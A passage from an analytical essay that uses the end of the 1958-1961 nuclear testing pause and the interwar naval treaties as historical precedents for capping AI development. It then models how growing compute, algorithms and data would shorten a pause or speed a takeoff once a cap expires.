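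The dispute over Berlin probably affected the timing. Khrushchev had threatened to end Western rights in the city, he and Kennedy failed to reach a settlement when they met in June 1961, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August. If the Soviet government wanted to intimidate its opponents, it had good reason to explode a 50-megaton bomb that autumn. But if Sakharov remembered correctly, Khrushchev had already decided to test when the wall went up, so the wall can't have been the cause. The National Security Archive (2003) also credits pressure from people on both sides who wanted to develop new weapons with ending the moratorium.

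These causes overlap, so they don't account for separate shares of the surge. A single explosion could be a test that designers had postponed since 1958, that engineers had prepared in secret, and that Khrushchev wanted in 1961 because of Berlin.

### Why the pause was fragile

The pause was short enough for both countries to keep their experts, test sites and unfinished designs. It had no inspections, but better monitoring might not have prevented the surprise. The network under discussion in Geneva would have detected explosions, and the Soviet Union was preparing to test without setting off any. An AI pause that inspectors enforced only by looking for large training runs would have the same weakness.

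After 1959 the testing pause also had no agreed end date, and neither side had to give notice before ending it. Whichever side chose to end it could prepare first, which in atmospheric testing gave a lead of almost eight months. The side that was behind had more reason to end the pause, and by the end of 1958 the Soviet Union had conducted 83 tests, compared with 194 by the United States.

This case shows that a pause of this kind can end in a surge, but one example, made unusual by the Berlin crisis, is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

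### Later deadlines

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The two countries began to observe the limit on 31 March 1976, which gave them almost 21 months for larger tests. The U.S. Department of Energy's list of tests includes several high-yield American tests in March 1976, just before the limit applied.

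The total number of tests barely changed. The United States conducted 24, 22, 22 and 20 tests in the years 1973 to 1976. The Soviet Union conducted 17, 21, 19 and 21 in the same years, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Designers seem to have used the time for tests that the treaty would prohibit, without testing more often. The limit certainly constrained the Soviet Union, whose largest test fell from 4,000 kilotons in 1971–1975 to 180 kilotons in 1976–1980.

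France and China conducted a few last tests before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. France interrupted its moratorium for six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, after saying that it would sign the treaty once they were finished. China tested until July 1996. These were few compared with the tests in 1958. According to Lendon (2026) in *Good news*, France has conducted 210 tests in total and China 45.

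### Bans without a surge

The surprise of 1961 led the United States to set up a Test Readiness Program in 1963 to maintain the equipment and skills for atmospheric testing in case the Limited Test Ban Treaty collapsed. It never resumed atmospheric tests. Being ready to break out of a limit doesn't by itself lead a country to do so, and it may make a rival's breakout less rewarding. But the treaty also still allowed underground tests, and the United States conducted 45 of them in 1964 and 56 in 1968, so its weapon designers had much less to gain from leaving the treaty than they would have under a complete ban.

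The moratoria of the 1990s are stronger contrary evidence because they covered every kind of explosion. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, according to NTI's *Central Test Site of Russia on Novaya Zemlya*, and Russia later extended the Soviet moratorium. The United States last tested in September 1992 and began its own moratorium the following month. It did not rush to test beforehand. Excluding joint tests with Britain, it conducted eight tests in 1990, seven in 1991 and six in 1992.

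The American moratorium also had end dates at first. In July 1993 President Clinton extended it until at least September 1994, and in March 1994 he extended it again to September 1995. Both dates passed without a test. Clinton signed the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate never approved it. The Department of Energy has had instructions ever since to stay ready to resume underground testing.

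The United States now has more to lose from renewed testing than the Soviet Union had in 1961, because it has conducted more tests than any other country. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other nations to follow if the United States resumes full tests, which would let them catch up on nuclear knowledge. American laboratories also have substitutes for full tests, and Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy tests weapons all the time without nuclear explosions. A pause is easier to keep when the leading party benefits from it and has another way to do the essential work.

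The comprehensive test ban treaty has never entered into force, although 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). Even so, only North Korea has openly tested nuclear weapons since 1998, most recently in September 2017. Lendon reported that in January 2026 the current period without a known nuclear explosion became the longest since 1945.

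### The moratoria in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant explosions or missile tests. A week later President Putin told the Russian military to begin preparing for tests.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said that the United States would return to testing, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere, but he gave no date. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Yeaw accused China of a secret underground explosion on 22 June 2020, which China denies. A week after Yeaw's speech, Russia's disarmament ambassador warned that an American withdrawal from the moratorium would set off a domino effect, according to HotNews.ro's *Rusia avertizează asupra unui „efect de domino”*.

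As of early October 2026, neither the United States nor Russia was known to have resumed full-scale nuclear testing. In September Kommersant described the voluntary moratorium as still in place but in doubt.

The dispute over very small explosions is hard to settle. American officials put the alleged Chinese test at the equivalent of ten tonnes of TNT, but the head of the treaty's monitoring organisation says its network can only observe explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. Testers might also hide a larger explosion by muffling it in a big underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate such a test, so that the United States could learn to recognise a real one.

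## Warships under the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are a closer match for an expiring AI cap than the pause in nuclear testing. They limited hardware, and every navy knew years ahead when the limits could end. Warships also take years to design and build, so a navy that wanted to expand quickly in 1937 had to prepare while the treaties were still in force.

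### What the treaties limited

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning very large battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Treaty with France and Italy. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), mainly limits capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers (similar in size, but faster and less armoured). The treaty capped each country's total tonnage of these ships, in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre (barrel width) above 16 inches. With a few exceptions, no country could start building one before November 1931.

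Japan accepted the smallest share of the three partly because its chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the limits would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

Most other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but a navy could have as many as it liked. The London Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed much of this gap by setting totals for cruisers (fast, medium-sized warships), destroyers and submarines. It also extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new totals.

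| Type of ship (limit in tons) | Limited from | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
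| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The London Treaty's totals expired automatically on 31 December 1936. The Washington Treaty could end the same day only if a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934.

### Mutsu and the paper battlecruisers

The Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, 19 days after Japan commissioned the battleship Mutsu (MaritimeQuest, *Mutsu*, 2007). Work on the ship had begun in 1918, so the conference could at most have led Japan to hurry the last stage. Navy General Board, a naval history website, lists Mutsu among the ships still under construction when the delegates met, which suggests that Japan commissioned it before it was finished.

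The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the negotiations by proposing that every country scrap its unfinished capital ships. Japan refused to give up Mutsu. Keeping that 33,800-ton ship led other countries to build much more tonnage than that. Negotiators judged ships partly by whether their designs reflected the lessons of the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and by that standard Mutsu would give Japan two modern ships instead of one. The United States therefore insisted on finishing two more of its own. Hansard (1922), the record of parliamentary debates, quotes Austen Chamberlain as saying that Britain then had "no alternative" but to build two new ships to preserve the ratios.

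The final treaty allowed five battleships that Hughes had wanted to rule out. In return, the United States scrapped two older ships and Britain scrapped four. The total tonnage of American capital ships still rose from 500,650 to 525,850, while the British total fell from 580,450 to 558,950.

Which American ships survived also depended on how far work on them had advanced. Hughes suggested finishing those on which the country had spent the most, so West Virginia replaced Washington on the list. Work on Washington stopped two days after the signing, when the ship was 75.9% complete, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*. A rule like this rewards fast spending before negotiations.

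Britain raised its baseline more cheaply. A few weeks before the conference, it formally ordered four huge battlecruisers that the Treasury had no intention of funding. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that the ships were bargaining counters. Britain then offered to give them up, and the conference counted their tonnage as part of the British sacrifice. If a baseline includes orders, a country can therefore get credit for giving up hardware it never meant to buy.

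### Cruisers and other ships outside the limits

The Washington Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the maximum size soon became standard. By 1930 Britain had built or started 15 heavy cruisers and Japan 12. The London Treaty then set those numbers as their maximums, so eight years of building without a limit on numbers had determined the next limit. The treaty allowed the United States 18, of which 15, totalling 150,000 tons, were expected to be complete by 1935.

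The halt on battleships was only one reason for this. Britain wanted cruisers to protect its trade routes whatever happened to its battleships, and at a conference in Geneva in 1927 it sought to keep 70 of them. In the years after the Washington Treaty, Britain started building almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined, according to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute.

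Cruisers also replaced only part of the lost capital-ship construction. The Washington Treaty made the United States abandon 13 unfinished capital ships, most of which would have exceeded 40,000 tons. Fifteen cruisers of 10,000 tons each add up to far less. Total tonnage followed no common pattern across the navies. According to figures in Hansard, the British total halved to about 1.25 million tons between November 1918 and January 1930, while the American total grew by about 10% and the Japanese by 22%.

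The treaty also let each country build two aircraft carriers from capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. According to a U.S. Navy history, countries had used nearly all of their battleship allowances but little of their carrier allowances. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan produced Akagi and Kaga in the same way. These conversions put hulls and money into a weapon that few people yet considered decisive.

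Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count, because the treaty's definition excluded them. Japan laid down Ryūjō in 1929 with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. The London Treaty closed this gap a year later by redefining a carrier as any surface warship built specifically to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The negotiators could fix the definition because they met again, but that was eight years after the first treaty.

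### Ships designed for conversion

Under the London Treaty, a cruiser with guns larger than 6.1 inches counted as heavy. Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it designed the four ships of the Mogami class as light cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns. It declared them at 8,500 tons, although they turned out considerably heavier. The designers left room in the gun mountings for larger weapons. In 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had lapsed, Japanese dockyards turned all four ships into heavy cruisers by replacing the guns on each with ten 8-inch guns.

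The conversion came too late to surprise anyone in 1937, and other navies had already reacted to the original ships. The United States designed large light cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns, and Britain designed some with twelve.

Japan similarly prepared some auxiliaries, the ships that support a fleet, for later conversion. An auxiliary did not count toward the London Treaty's totals if it had no armour, a design speed of 20 knots or less and no equipment for landing aircraft, among other conditions. These rules covered only the ship as built, not what a shipyard could add later. Japan designed the submarine tenders Tsurugizaki and Takasaki, laid down in 1934 and 1935, so that they could become aircraft carriers.

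Takasaki entered service as the carrier Zuihō in December 1940, and Tsurugizaki followed as Shōhō about a year later. Each displaced roughly 11,000 tons and carried about 30 aircraft. Japan converted another submarine tender and two seaplane tenders during the war. The five small carriers were useful, but each conversion took many months, so they couldn't have given Japan a sudden lead when the treaties ended.

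Negotiators had foreseen this trick for civilian ships, and the Washington Treaty prohibited preparing merchant ships to carry weapons in peacetime, except by strengthening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. A comparable rule for auxiliaries would have required inspectors to judge a ship's internal structure, and the treaties did not provide for any.

### Plans for 1937

Neither treaty restricted design work. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked for plans for a battleship far above the limits, and engineers worked through more than twenty versions. Japan laid down Yamato in November 1937, ten months after the treaties lapsed. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit, and carried 18.1-inch guns.

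Britain moved sooner, although it had wanted the limits to continue. It laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could, and three more by the end of July. Preparing for the end of a limit is therefore poor evidence that a country wants the limit to end.

Navies could also start ships before the limits expired and finish them afterward. The London Treaty's totals applied to the tonnage each navy had completed by 31 December 1936. The treaty let navies start replacements for cruisers and submarines that would become too old in 1937, 1938 or 1939. It also let Japan lay down 19,200 tons of submarines early, as long as Japan completed no more than 12,000 tons of them before the treaty ended. These provisions kept shipyards employed, but they also ensured that ships would be under construction when the limits expired.

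The next table gives the tonnage of capital ships laid down each year, in thousands of tons, with the number of ships in brackets. The tonnages are rounded design figures, and those before 1922 use a slightly different measure.

| Year | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 0 | 65 (2) | 0 |
| 1920 | 0 | 423 (10) | 162 (4) |
| 1921 | 0 | 130 (3) | 82 (2) |
| 1922 | 70 (2) | 0 | 0 |
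| 1923–1936 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1937 | 175 (5) | 35 (1) | 64 (1) |
| 1938 | 0 | 35 (1) | 64 (1) |
| 1939 | 80 (2) | 105 (3) | 0 |

After Britain started its two permitted capital ships in 1922, the British, American and Japanese navies laid down no others for 14 years.

### The escalator clause

When Japan walked out of the second London conference in January 1936, the United States, Britain and France negotiated a treaty without it. The treaty was due to remain in force until the end of 1942 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). It dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on individual ships. A battleship could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 14 inches. Each party also had to tell the others about its building plans every year and give details of each new ship at least four months before laying it down.

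The treaty limited the battleships of three governments while Japan could build whatever it wanted, so it included two ways of raising the limits. The first was automatic. If any country that had signed the Washington Treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit on guns by 1 April 1937, the maximum would return to 16 inches. Japan did not accept it, and the limit rose. Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard* notes that British designers had begun studying the next class before this happened. The five British battleships laid down in 1937 kept their 14-inch guns, but the United States switched its new ships to 16-inch guns.

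The second was the escalator clause. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a ship above the limits, any party could announce that it intended to exceed them too, but it had to say by how much and why. The parties would then consult to keep the increase as small as possible, and after three months each could go ahead unless they had agreed otherwise.

Britain, the United States and France invoked the escalator clause of the 1936 London treaty in March 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building battleships above the limit of 35,000 tons. In June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons, though Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being. The limit therefore rose by a negotiated amount instead of disappearing, even though Japan, which had one of the world's three largest navies, had left the treaty system.

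The escalator clause depended on the other parties knowing what Japan was building. When they invoked it, Yamato had already been under construction for almost five months, and they did not know how big the ship was. The United States laid down its first 45,000-ton battleship in June 1940. An escalator clause can help keep the remaining parties in an agreement after one leaves, but it can't make up for the time they lose before they discover that it is building beyond the limits.

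### Whether expiry caused the buildup

Construction increased in the late 1930s. Britain had 18 destroyers under construction in June 1935, according to Hansard (1935), and 48 in July 1937, according to US Navy figures in the United Press Association's *Bigger Navies*. Japan's number rose from 8 to 14 over the same period. By November 1938 the naval powers other than Japan were building 1.82 million tons of warships, according to the United Press Association's *Democracies' Great Tonnage*.

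The end of the treaties does not seem to have simply released postponed construction. If it had, the surge should have been clearest in battleships, which the treaties restricted most. By the end of 1939, Britain had laid down seven new battleships and the United States five. The Washington Treaty's original timetable for replacing old battleships would have allowed each country to start 15 by then: ten between 1931 and 1936, which the London Treaty cancelled, and five more after that.

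The timetable allowed construction but didn't require it, and both governments might have built less than it allowed during the Depression. Even so, neither built fast enough to suggest it was making up for the missing years. One reason was that the halt had damaged the industry. *British Naval Policy*, an online history, describes how low warship orders in the years after the First World War affected shipyards, steelmakers and the specialised manufacturers of guns and ammunition. If the firms that made armour and guns have shrunk, a country can't quickly build battleships once it is allowed to.

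Politics explains the rearmament better than the expiry of the limits does. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, left the League of Nations and demanded a fleet as large as the American or British one. Dingman argues that the treaties collapsed because the ideas, economics and politics behind them had changed. In the 1920s, governments saw arms spending as waste that held back prosperity, but by the mid-1930s they saw it as a way to revive their economies. These changes made governments want more ships and also made them less willing to renew the limits.

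The United States began rearming well before the limits ended. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered nearly $250 million of warship construction soon after taking office in 1933. A year later he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years. Japan had not yet given notice that it would leave the treaty system, and the programme aimed to bring the navy up to its treaty limits.

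The end of the treaties affected when navies built battleships and how large they made them. Britain's keel-laying on New Year's Day 1937 is hard to explain any other way, and Yamato would have been illegal a year earlier. But the end of the treaties probably had much less effect on the three countries' total naval spending, which depended on the threat of war. That threat would have put the treaties under great strain even if they had contained no end date.

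### An overhang in the American navy

The United States was below several of its limits for years. In 1925 the navy's senior officer, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended building 10,000-ton cruisers. Congress authorised eight but at first funded only two. After authorising ships, Congress had to vote the money separately, and either house could still cut or eliminate the programme (U.S. Naval Institute, 1938). For much of the 1920s, the American budget restricted cruisers and carriers more than the treaties did. But the halt on battleships did constrain the United States, which had abandoned more than a dozen that it was already building.

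AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good examples of overhang, but it did not cover navies. When a reader suggested the Washington Treaty, Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the survey, looked at the total tonnage of many countries' navies since 1865. The American navy appeared to show an overhang between the wars. The Italian navy might have, but no other great power's did.

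Heninger then discussed the figures with a naval history blogger, who convinced him not to trust them. The figures mixed warships with support ships, and ships in service with ships in reserve. Some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Newspaper figures from the time have similar problems. The United Press Association reported 1.22 million tons for Britain in July 1937 and 2.13 million in November 1938. No country could have built 900,000 tons of warships in 16 months, so the two totals must have been based on different things.

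Heninger concluded that something similar to an overhang might have occurred in the American navy, but that the underlying dynamics seemed different. He argued that the size of an industrial country's fleet depends mostly on the international situation and much less on the technology.

One commenter thought Heninger was dismissing a good example. Countries built few ships between the wars, but aircraft improved continuously, with stronger engines and better methods of taking off and landing at sea. When the United States began building carriers in large numbers, it could equip them with far better planes. The commenter counted each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one and calculated that wartime construction added more than eight times the pre-war carrier force. He also argued that an overhang doesn't require a full return to the earlier trend, because a sudden rise after a pause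 can be dangerous even if the country ends up with less than it would have had without the pause.

The blogger replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the war it would not have had more than thirty full-sized carriers in 1945, with or without the treaties. He also disputed the commenter's claim that only carriers mattered, pointing out that carriers sank just two battleships at sea and needed a great many planes to do it.

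The commenter is right that an unrestricted technology can make restricted hardware more valuable by the time a limit ends, as better algorithms could during a cap on AI chips. But the carrier figures are weak evidence about expiry. Most of the growth came after Pearl Harbor, which was five years after the treaties lapsed. The United States didn't start building the last carrier in its 135,000-ton allowance until 1936, so the treaties can't have held back many American carriers before then.

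## What keeps growing while AI development is capped

An AI cap would let some inputs to development keep growing, much as the naval treaties let aircraft keep improving. The speed of development after the cap ended would depend on how much these inputs had grown and how much additional compute speeds up research.

### The inputs and their growth rates

Six inputs matter most: installed chips, the computing power of each chip, the factories and electricity needed to make and run them, algorithms, training data, and methods that get more out of an existing model. Which of these can keep growing depends on the cap.

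| Input | Cap on size of training runs | Cap on number of chips owned | Halt to chip production | Capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Grow | Fixed | Grow only until stored chips run out | Grow |
| Computing power per chip | Grows | Grows as owners replace old chips | Designs improve, but nobody makes them | Grows |
| Factories and electricity | Grow | Can grow | Electricity can grow | Grow |
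| Algorithms | Improve | Improve, probably more slowly | Improve, probably more slowly | Improve, but some stay unused |
| Training data | Grows | Grows, limited by compute | Grows, limited by compute | Grows |
| Methods for existing models | Improve | Improve | Improve | Improve up to the ceiling |

The stock of AI compute is growing quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, projected that it would grow 2.25 times a year from March 2025. By December 2027 the world would have the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, ten times as much as at the start. The forecast is based on bottlenecks in the supply chain, and it counts growth from both more chips and better designs.

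Better and cheaper chips explain only part of that growth. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites data from the research organisation Epoch AI showing that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 2.2 times as much after three years.

Algorithms seem to improve faster than chips. Barnett also cites a 2024 finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of 3.5, but the 95% confidence interval is about 1.9 to 37.

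If a treaty limited training runs to 10^24 operations and algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve what had needed 2.7 × 10^25 operations at the start. To hold capability constant, the treaty would have to lower its limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 operations.

These inputs also take different lengths of time to produce results. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three ways AI could speed up its own development: improving software, designing better chips, and expanding chip production. The time lags increase in that order. A better algorithm found during a cap could therefore be in use soon after the cap ended, while a factory begun during the cap might still be unfinished.

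### A pause while compute grows

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a way to calculate how much a growing stock of compute would shorten the effect of a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a single AI developer. Its capability, F, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, its AI fully automates software engineering. At 1, its AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability rises at the rate

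F′ = φ(F)(xK)^ε

K is the developer's compute and x is the share it spends on capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F. It rises with F because better AI does research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed responds to compute. Quadrupling compute makes research four times as fast if ε is 1, but only twice as fast if ε is 1/2.

Compute grows exponentially, so research capacity, (xK)^ε, does too, at a rate γ equal to ε times the growth rate of compute. Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) separates capability from time. Moving from one level of capability to another therefore takes a fixed amount of accumulated research capacity, no matter when the developer does the work. By month t, a developer that never pauses has accumulated research capacity proportional to e^(γt) − 1.

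Now suppose that it stops capability research in month z for δ months, while its compute continues to grow. It loses research capacity proportional to e^(γ(z+δ)) − e^(γz), and has to make up that amount before it reaches any later milestone. If a milestone would have arrived in month t_0 without the pause, it arrives in month t_p, where

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt_0) + e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1)

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, ε is 1/2, and the whole path takes 18 months without a pause. Research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months, and e^(γt) equals 2^(t/12). For a 12-month pause at the very start, the formula gives

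2^(t_p/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(12/12) − 1 = 3.83

so t_p is 23.2 months. A pause of 12 months delays the end by only 5.2. When the developer resumes, it has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast. It covers the remaining path in 11.2 months instead of 18.

Development is faster after the pause than it would have been without it, so the developer gradually catches up. The first milestone after the pause comes 12 months late, the halfway point about six months late and the end about five. But the developer never gets ahead of its original schedule, because the pause always adds a positive amount to the right-hand side of the formula.

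A later pause delays the end more, because less of the path remains for catching up. If the same 12-month pause starts in month 12, it delays the end by 9.3 months. A two-year pause at the start delays the end by 12.5 months, and the rest of the path then takes only 6.5 months. A longer pause also lets a rival that breaks it catch up faster. Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a rival's catch-up time would fall from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months two years later.

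The developer could use its extra compute for safety research or customers instead of faster development. After a 12-month pause, it could repeat the original 18-month schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half. So whether growing compute speeds up development depends partly on the rules that apply after the pause.

Gan's paper is a preprint, and its inputs are assumptions, several of them based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. The derivation is easy to check by hand, but the figure of 5.2 months is only as reliable as the scenario, which assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. Companies that couldn't train stronger models might buy fewer chips, or buy more to be ready. If compute grew by a factor of 2.25 a year, as in the AI 2027 forecast, the same pause would delay the end by 7.1 months.

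### Ten years of growth under Plan A

Plan A would let compute accumulate for much longer. According to the plan's supplement, the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year from 2034 to 2040. Tom Davidson of Forethought rounds this to a 100-fold increase by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, or 10,000-fold in all. He calculates how fast AI could then improve its own software if the agreement broke down.

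The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an AI-driven research takeoff about five times as fast. With 100 times the compute of 2030, a takeoff in 2033 would be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5). By 2040, after four tenfold increases, it would be about 600 times as fast (5^4). A takeoff that would last a year with 2030 compute would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

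The 2040 figure depends heavily on the slower growth assumed for the later years. Davidson uses the middle of the supplement's range for that growth. Using the bottom of the range would make the takeoff about 240 times as fast, and using the top would make it about 1,600 times as fast.

The result depends even more on how much additional compute speeds up research. A fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to an ε of about 0.7 in Gan's equation, because 10^0.7 is about 5. Gan's value of 0.5 gives a 3.2-fold speed-up for the same increase. The next table shows both calculations for different values of ε, keeping Gan's path at 18 months without a pause.

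| ε | Delay to the end from a 12-month pause at the start | Time from restart to the end | Speed-up from 100 times the compute | Speed-up from 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.6 months | 13.6 months | 3 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 5.2 months | 11.2 months | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 4.0 months | 10.0 months | 25 times | 630 times |
| 1 | 2.8 months | 8.8 months | 100 times | 10,000 times |

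For a one-year pause, varying ε across its whole range changes the end date by less than five months. After ten years of accumulation, the takeoff could last anywhere from less than an hour to about five weeks, depending on ε. A takeoff of less than an hour is implausible because even a developer with unlimited chips needs time to train a model, so the formula doesn't hold at such extremes.

There is little evidence about the value of ε, because nobody has observed fully automated AI research. For research by people, Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that labour accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at OpenAI and compute for the rest. That suggests a fairly low ε today, since buying chips does not add researchers. Once AI systems do the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so ε could be considerably higher.

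Forethought points out that the fivefold rule may not account for a more basic change. If a shortage of compute would otherwise prevent AI from rapidly improving its own software, the chips accumulated under Plan A might make such a takeoff possible. More companies and countries would also own enough compute to attempt one.

Gan's and Davidson's estimates are therefore closer than the figures of 5.2 months and 600 times suggest. Much of the difference comes from how long compute accumulates. It grows fourfold in Gan's one-year pause and 10,000-fold over Plan A's decade. Even with Gan's ε, the takeoff in 2040 would be 100 times as fast as it would be with 2030's compute.

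### Algorithms under a compute cap

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a compute cap might slow algorithmic progress too. To examine this, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied in July 2025 how much compute past innovations had required. The study covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

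Barnett checked the paper that introduced each innovation and, where it gave enough detail, estimated the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have remained possible under different caps. One cap limited total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and another limited researchers to eight H100 chips. Either cap would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

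Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations. Many such innovations do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers can confirm that they work without training a whole model. Some still require a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for training very large models across many chips, needed hardly any operations but used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. A cap of eight chips would therefore have prevented it, even though a cap on operations would have allowed it.

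Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep up to about 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. By Barnett's figures, that is enough hardware for at least half of the past innovations, which helps explain why the treaty would also restrict research directly.

The count of innovations doesn't measure how much progress a cap would have allowed, because some innovations matter far more than others. Barnett's estimates also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, and the study doesn't cover methods that companies keep secret. All of this may make innovation seem to need less compute than it does. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully, so some innovations that used more compute than a cap would allow might still have been possible under it.

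Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that trend continued, a fixed cap would become more restrictive over time. By 2028 the typical innovation in this group would need about 10^24 operations, and the typical hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett therefore thinks caps near those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

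### When research compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues expect compute to matter more. Their November 2025 paper forecasts AI's "time horizon", a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with a one-hour time horizon can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months.

The paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments and that compute limits the number of experiments. Algorithmic efficiency, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how strongly progress responds to experiments. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. So if compute for both training and experiments grows half as fast, time horizons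 also grow half as fast.

The evidence for this relationship is limited. The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share almost the same algorithms. As training compute rises, time horizons follow a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale over about four orders of magnitude. This supports the step of the argument about the effect of training compute, but it doesn't test whether experiments limit algorithmic progress.

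Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. In their model, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and delays AI that completes them 80% of the time by seven years. Since 2024, time horizons have grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months, so the dates are less useful than the finding that slower compute growth could cause long delays.

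A cap that stopped research compute from growing would not stop algorithmic progress immediately. With β set to 1 for illustration, a constant amount of research compute adds the same absolute gain in efficiency each year. If algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year when the cap began, they would be about 2.3 times as efficient after one year and 4.8 times after three. Without the cap, they would be more than 40 times as efficient after three years.

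This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. Many useful ideas can be tested with little compute, as Barnett found, so progress continues under a cap. But sustaining the rapid pace of recent years may require ever more compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. A cap could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially within a few years, yet developers could still have much better methods when it expired than when it began.

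Neither study covers research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly leave out the possibility that AI researchers could cause a takeoff through better software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* takes that possibility seriously and notes that manufacturing would not limit such progress. If existing chips can run enough capable AI researchers, a cap on new chips might slow algorithmic progress much less.

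Banning the use of an algorithm also leaves knowledge of it in place. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a party leaving the agreement could adopt all the prohibited algorithms almost at once. This would add to the advantage that party already had from its chips.

### Better use of existing models

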